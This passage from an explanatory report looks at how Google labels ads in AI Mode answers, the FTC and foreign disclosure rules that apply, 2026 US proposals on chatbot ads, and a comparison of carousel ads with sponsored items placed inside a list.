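Ads can also influence what people ask next. In Tang's experiment, 27 participants, more than a fifth of those who got ads, asked the chatbot about an advertised product, for example "is ted-ed affordable". In AI Mode, a follow-up question like that, about something for sale, could lead to another ad. An advertiser would see this as interest, while a critic would say that the first ad had steered the conversation.

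More of Tang's participants asked the chatbot to stop or remove the ads than clicked the "Sponsored" link to learn more, which only three or four did. People in a conversation apparently expect to deal with a problem by typing, so a menu button beside the label may get little use in AI Mode.

### What the law requires of the label

American law has no special rule for ads in AI answers. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applies it to ads that people could mistake for something else. Tech Brew's *Did you mean* describes the standard for sponsored content as "clear and conspicuous" disclosure and its enforcement as "messy in practice".

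The FTC's 2015 policy statement covers native advertising, meaning ads that resemble the content around them. The FTC considers the overall impression an ad makes on reasonable consumers, including how closely its style matches the unpaid content. The closer the match, the more the ad depends on its label to avoid misleading people. An ad can be deceptive even if its claims about the product are all true, because people may give more weight to a recommendation they think is independent. An ad can also be deceptive if it misleads only a significant minority of reasonable consumers.

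The FTC gave search engines more specific advice in 2013, when it wrote to Google and other search companies that paid results had become harder to distinguish from unpaid ones. It recommended visual cues, such as a clear border or shading, together with a plainly worded label. It said the label should be directly in front of a paid result or at the upper left of a block of them. The letter also covered newer ways of searching, including by voice. The recommendations are guidance rather than law, so the FTC would still have to prove deception in a particular case.

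As Google expands the ads to other countries, it has to follow those countries' rules. In the United Kingdom, the advertising industry's code requires ads to be "obviously identifiable as such". Misleading shoppers can also break the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Since April 2025, the competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover under the Act. Brazil's consumer code requires that people can identify an ad easily and immediately. India's 2023 guidelines on manipulative design prohibit disguised ads, including those that blend into the rest of an interface.

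In 2013 the High Court of Australia ruled that Google had not itself misled people through false sponsored links, because the advertisers had created them and Google had only passed them on. Google might not be able to rely on the same defense for an explainer, which its own model writes and the advertiser cannot edit. The court's reasoning does suit a product card, which uses the seller's own title and photograph.

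### Proposals on ads in AI assistants

American politicians began to address these ads directly in 2026. On 22 January, Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) published letters to the heads of seven technology companies, including Sundar Pichai, in which Markey asked how they would protect users from manipulation if they put ads in their chatbots. In the letter to OpenAI, he argues that moving ads from "passive browsing", such as looking at search results, into "active, personalized conversation" changes how people encounter them. AI Mode is both a search product and a conversation, so Google could describe its ads as a continuation of the old kind, while under Markey's argument they would count as the new kind.

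Representative Magaziner's *AI Advertising Disclosure Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill with a text dated 11 August, would require companies to disclose when an AI tool's response provides sponsored content. Google already labels its ads, so the bill would probably affect AI Mode less than it would affect a chatbot that included unlabeled paid recommendations in its sentences.

### A separate carousel and a sponsored item in a list

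*Ads for Agents* (2026), a paper on ads shown to AI agents instead of people, provides a useful checklist of five disclosure elements: a sponsored label, the advertiser's identity, an explanation of why the ad was selected, the commercial relationship, and separation from unpaid results. In the table, "separate carousel" refers to the carousel from Schwartz's November test, and "item in a list" refers to the ad from the coffee maker search.

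| Element | Separate carousel | Sponsored item in a list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sponsored label | One for the whole block | A small tag on the item |
| Advertiser's identity | Seller's name on the card | Seller's name on the item |
| Reason for selection | None visible, though the menu may offer one | None reported |
| Commercial relationship | Implied by "Sponsored" | Implied by "Sponsored" |
| Separation from unpaid results | Yes, after the end of the answer | No, with unpaid items around it |

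The carousel would probably satisfy the FTC's advice, since it is plainly labeled and separate from the answer. Its weak point is its heading, which sounds like a suggestion. Google could replace it with "Ads for related products". The experiments also support using the carousel, because people preferred labeled ads after the answer and a neutral carousel had little influence on their choices.

An ad that appears as an item in a list is harder to recognize, because only the small tag identifies it as an ad. People also liked labeled ads less in the middle of an answer. If a significant minority of shoppers missed the tag, the FTC could argue that the format is deceptive despite the word "Sponsored". A border around the item would help, as would a sentence in the answer saying that one of the suggestions is an ad.

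The text-link ads that Google tested in September are even closer to the ads in Tang's experiment. Schwartz reported that their "Sponsored" label was above the passage, where people should be more likely to see it than at the bottom right. A researcher could easily test how much more likely by showing people the September ads, the coffee maker list and the November carousel, and asking them to mark everything that someone had paid for.
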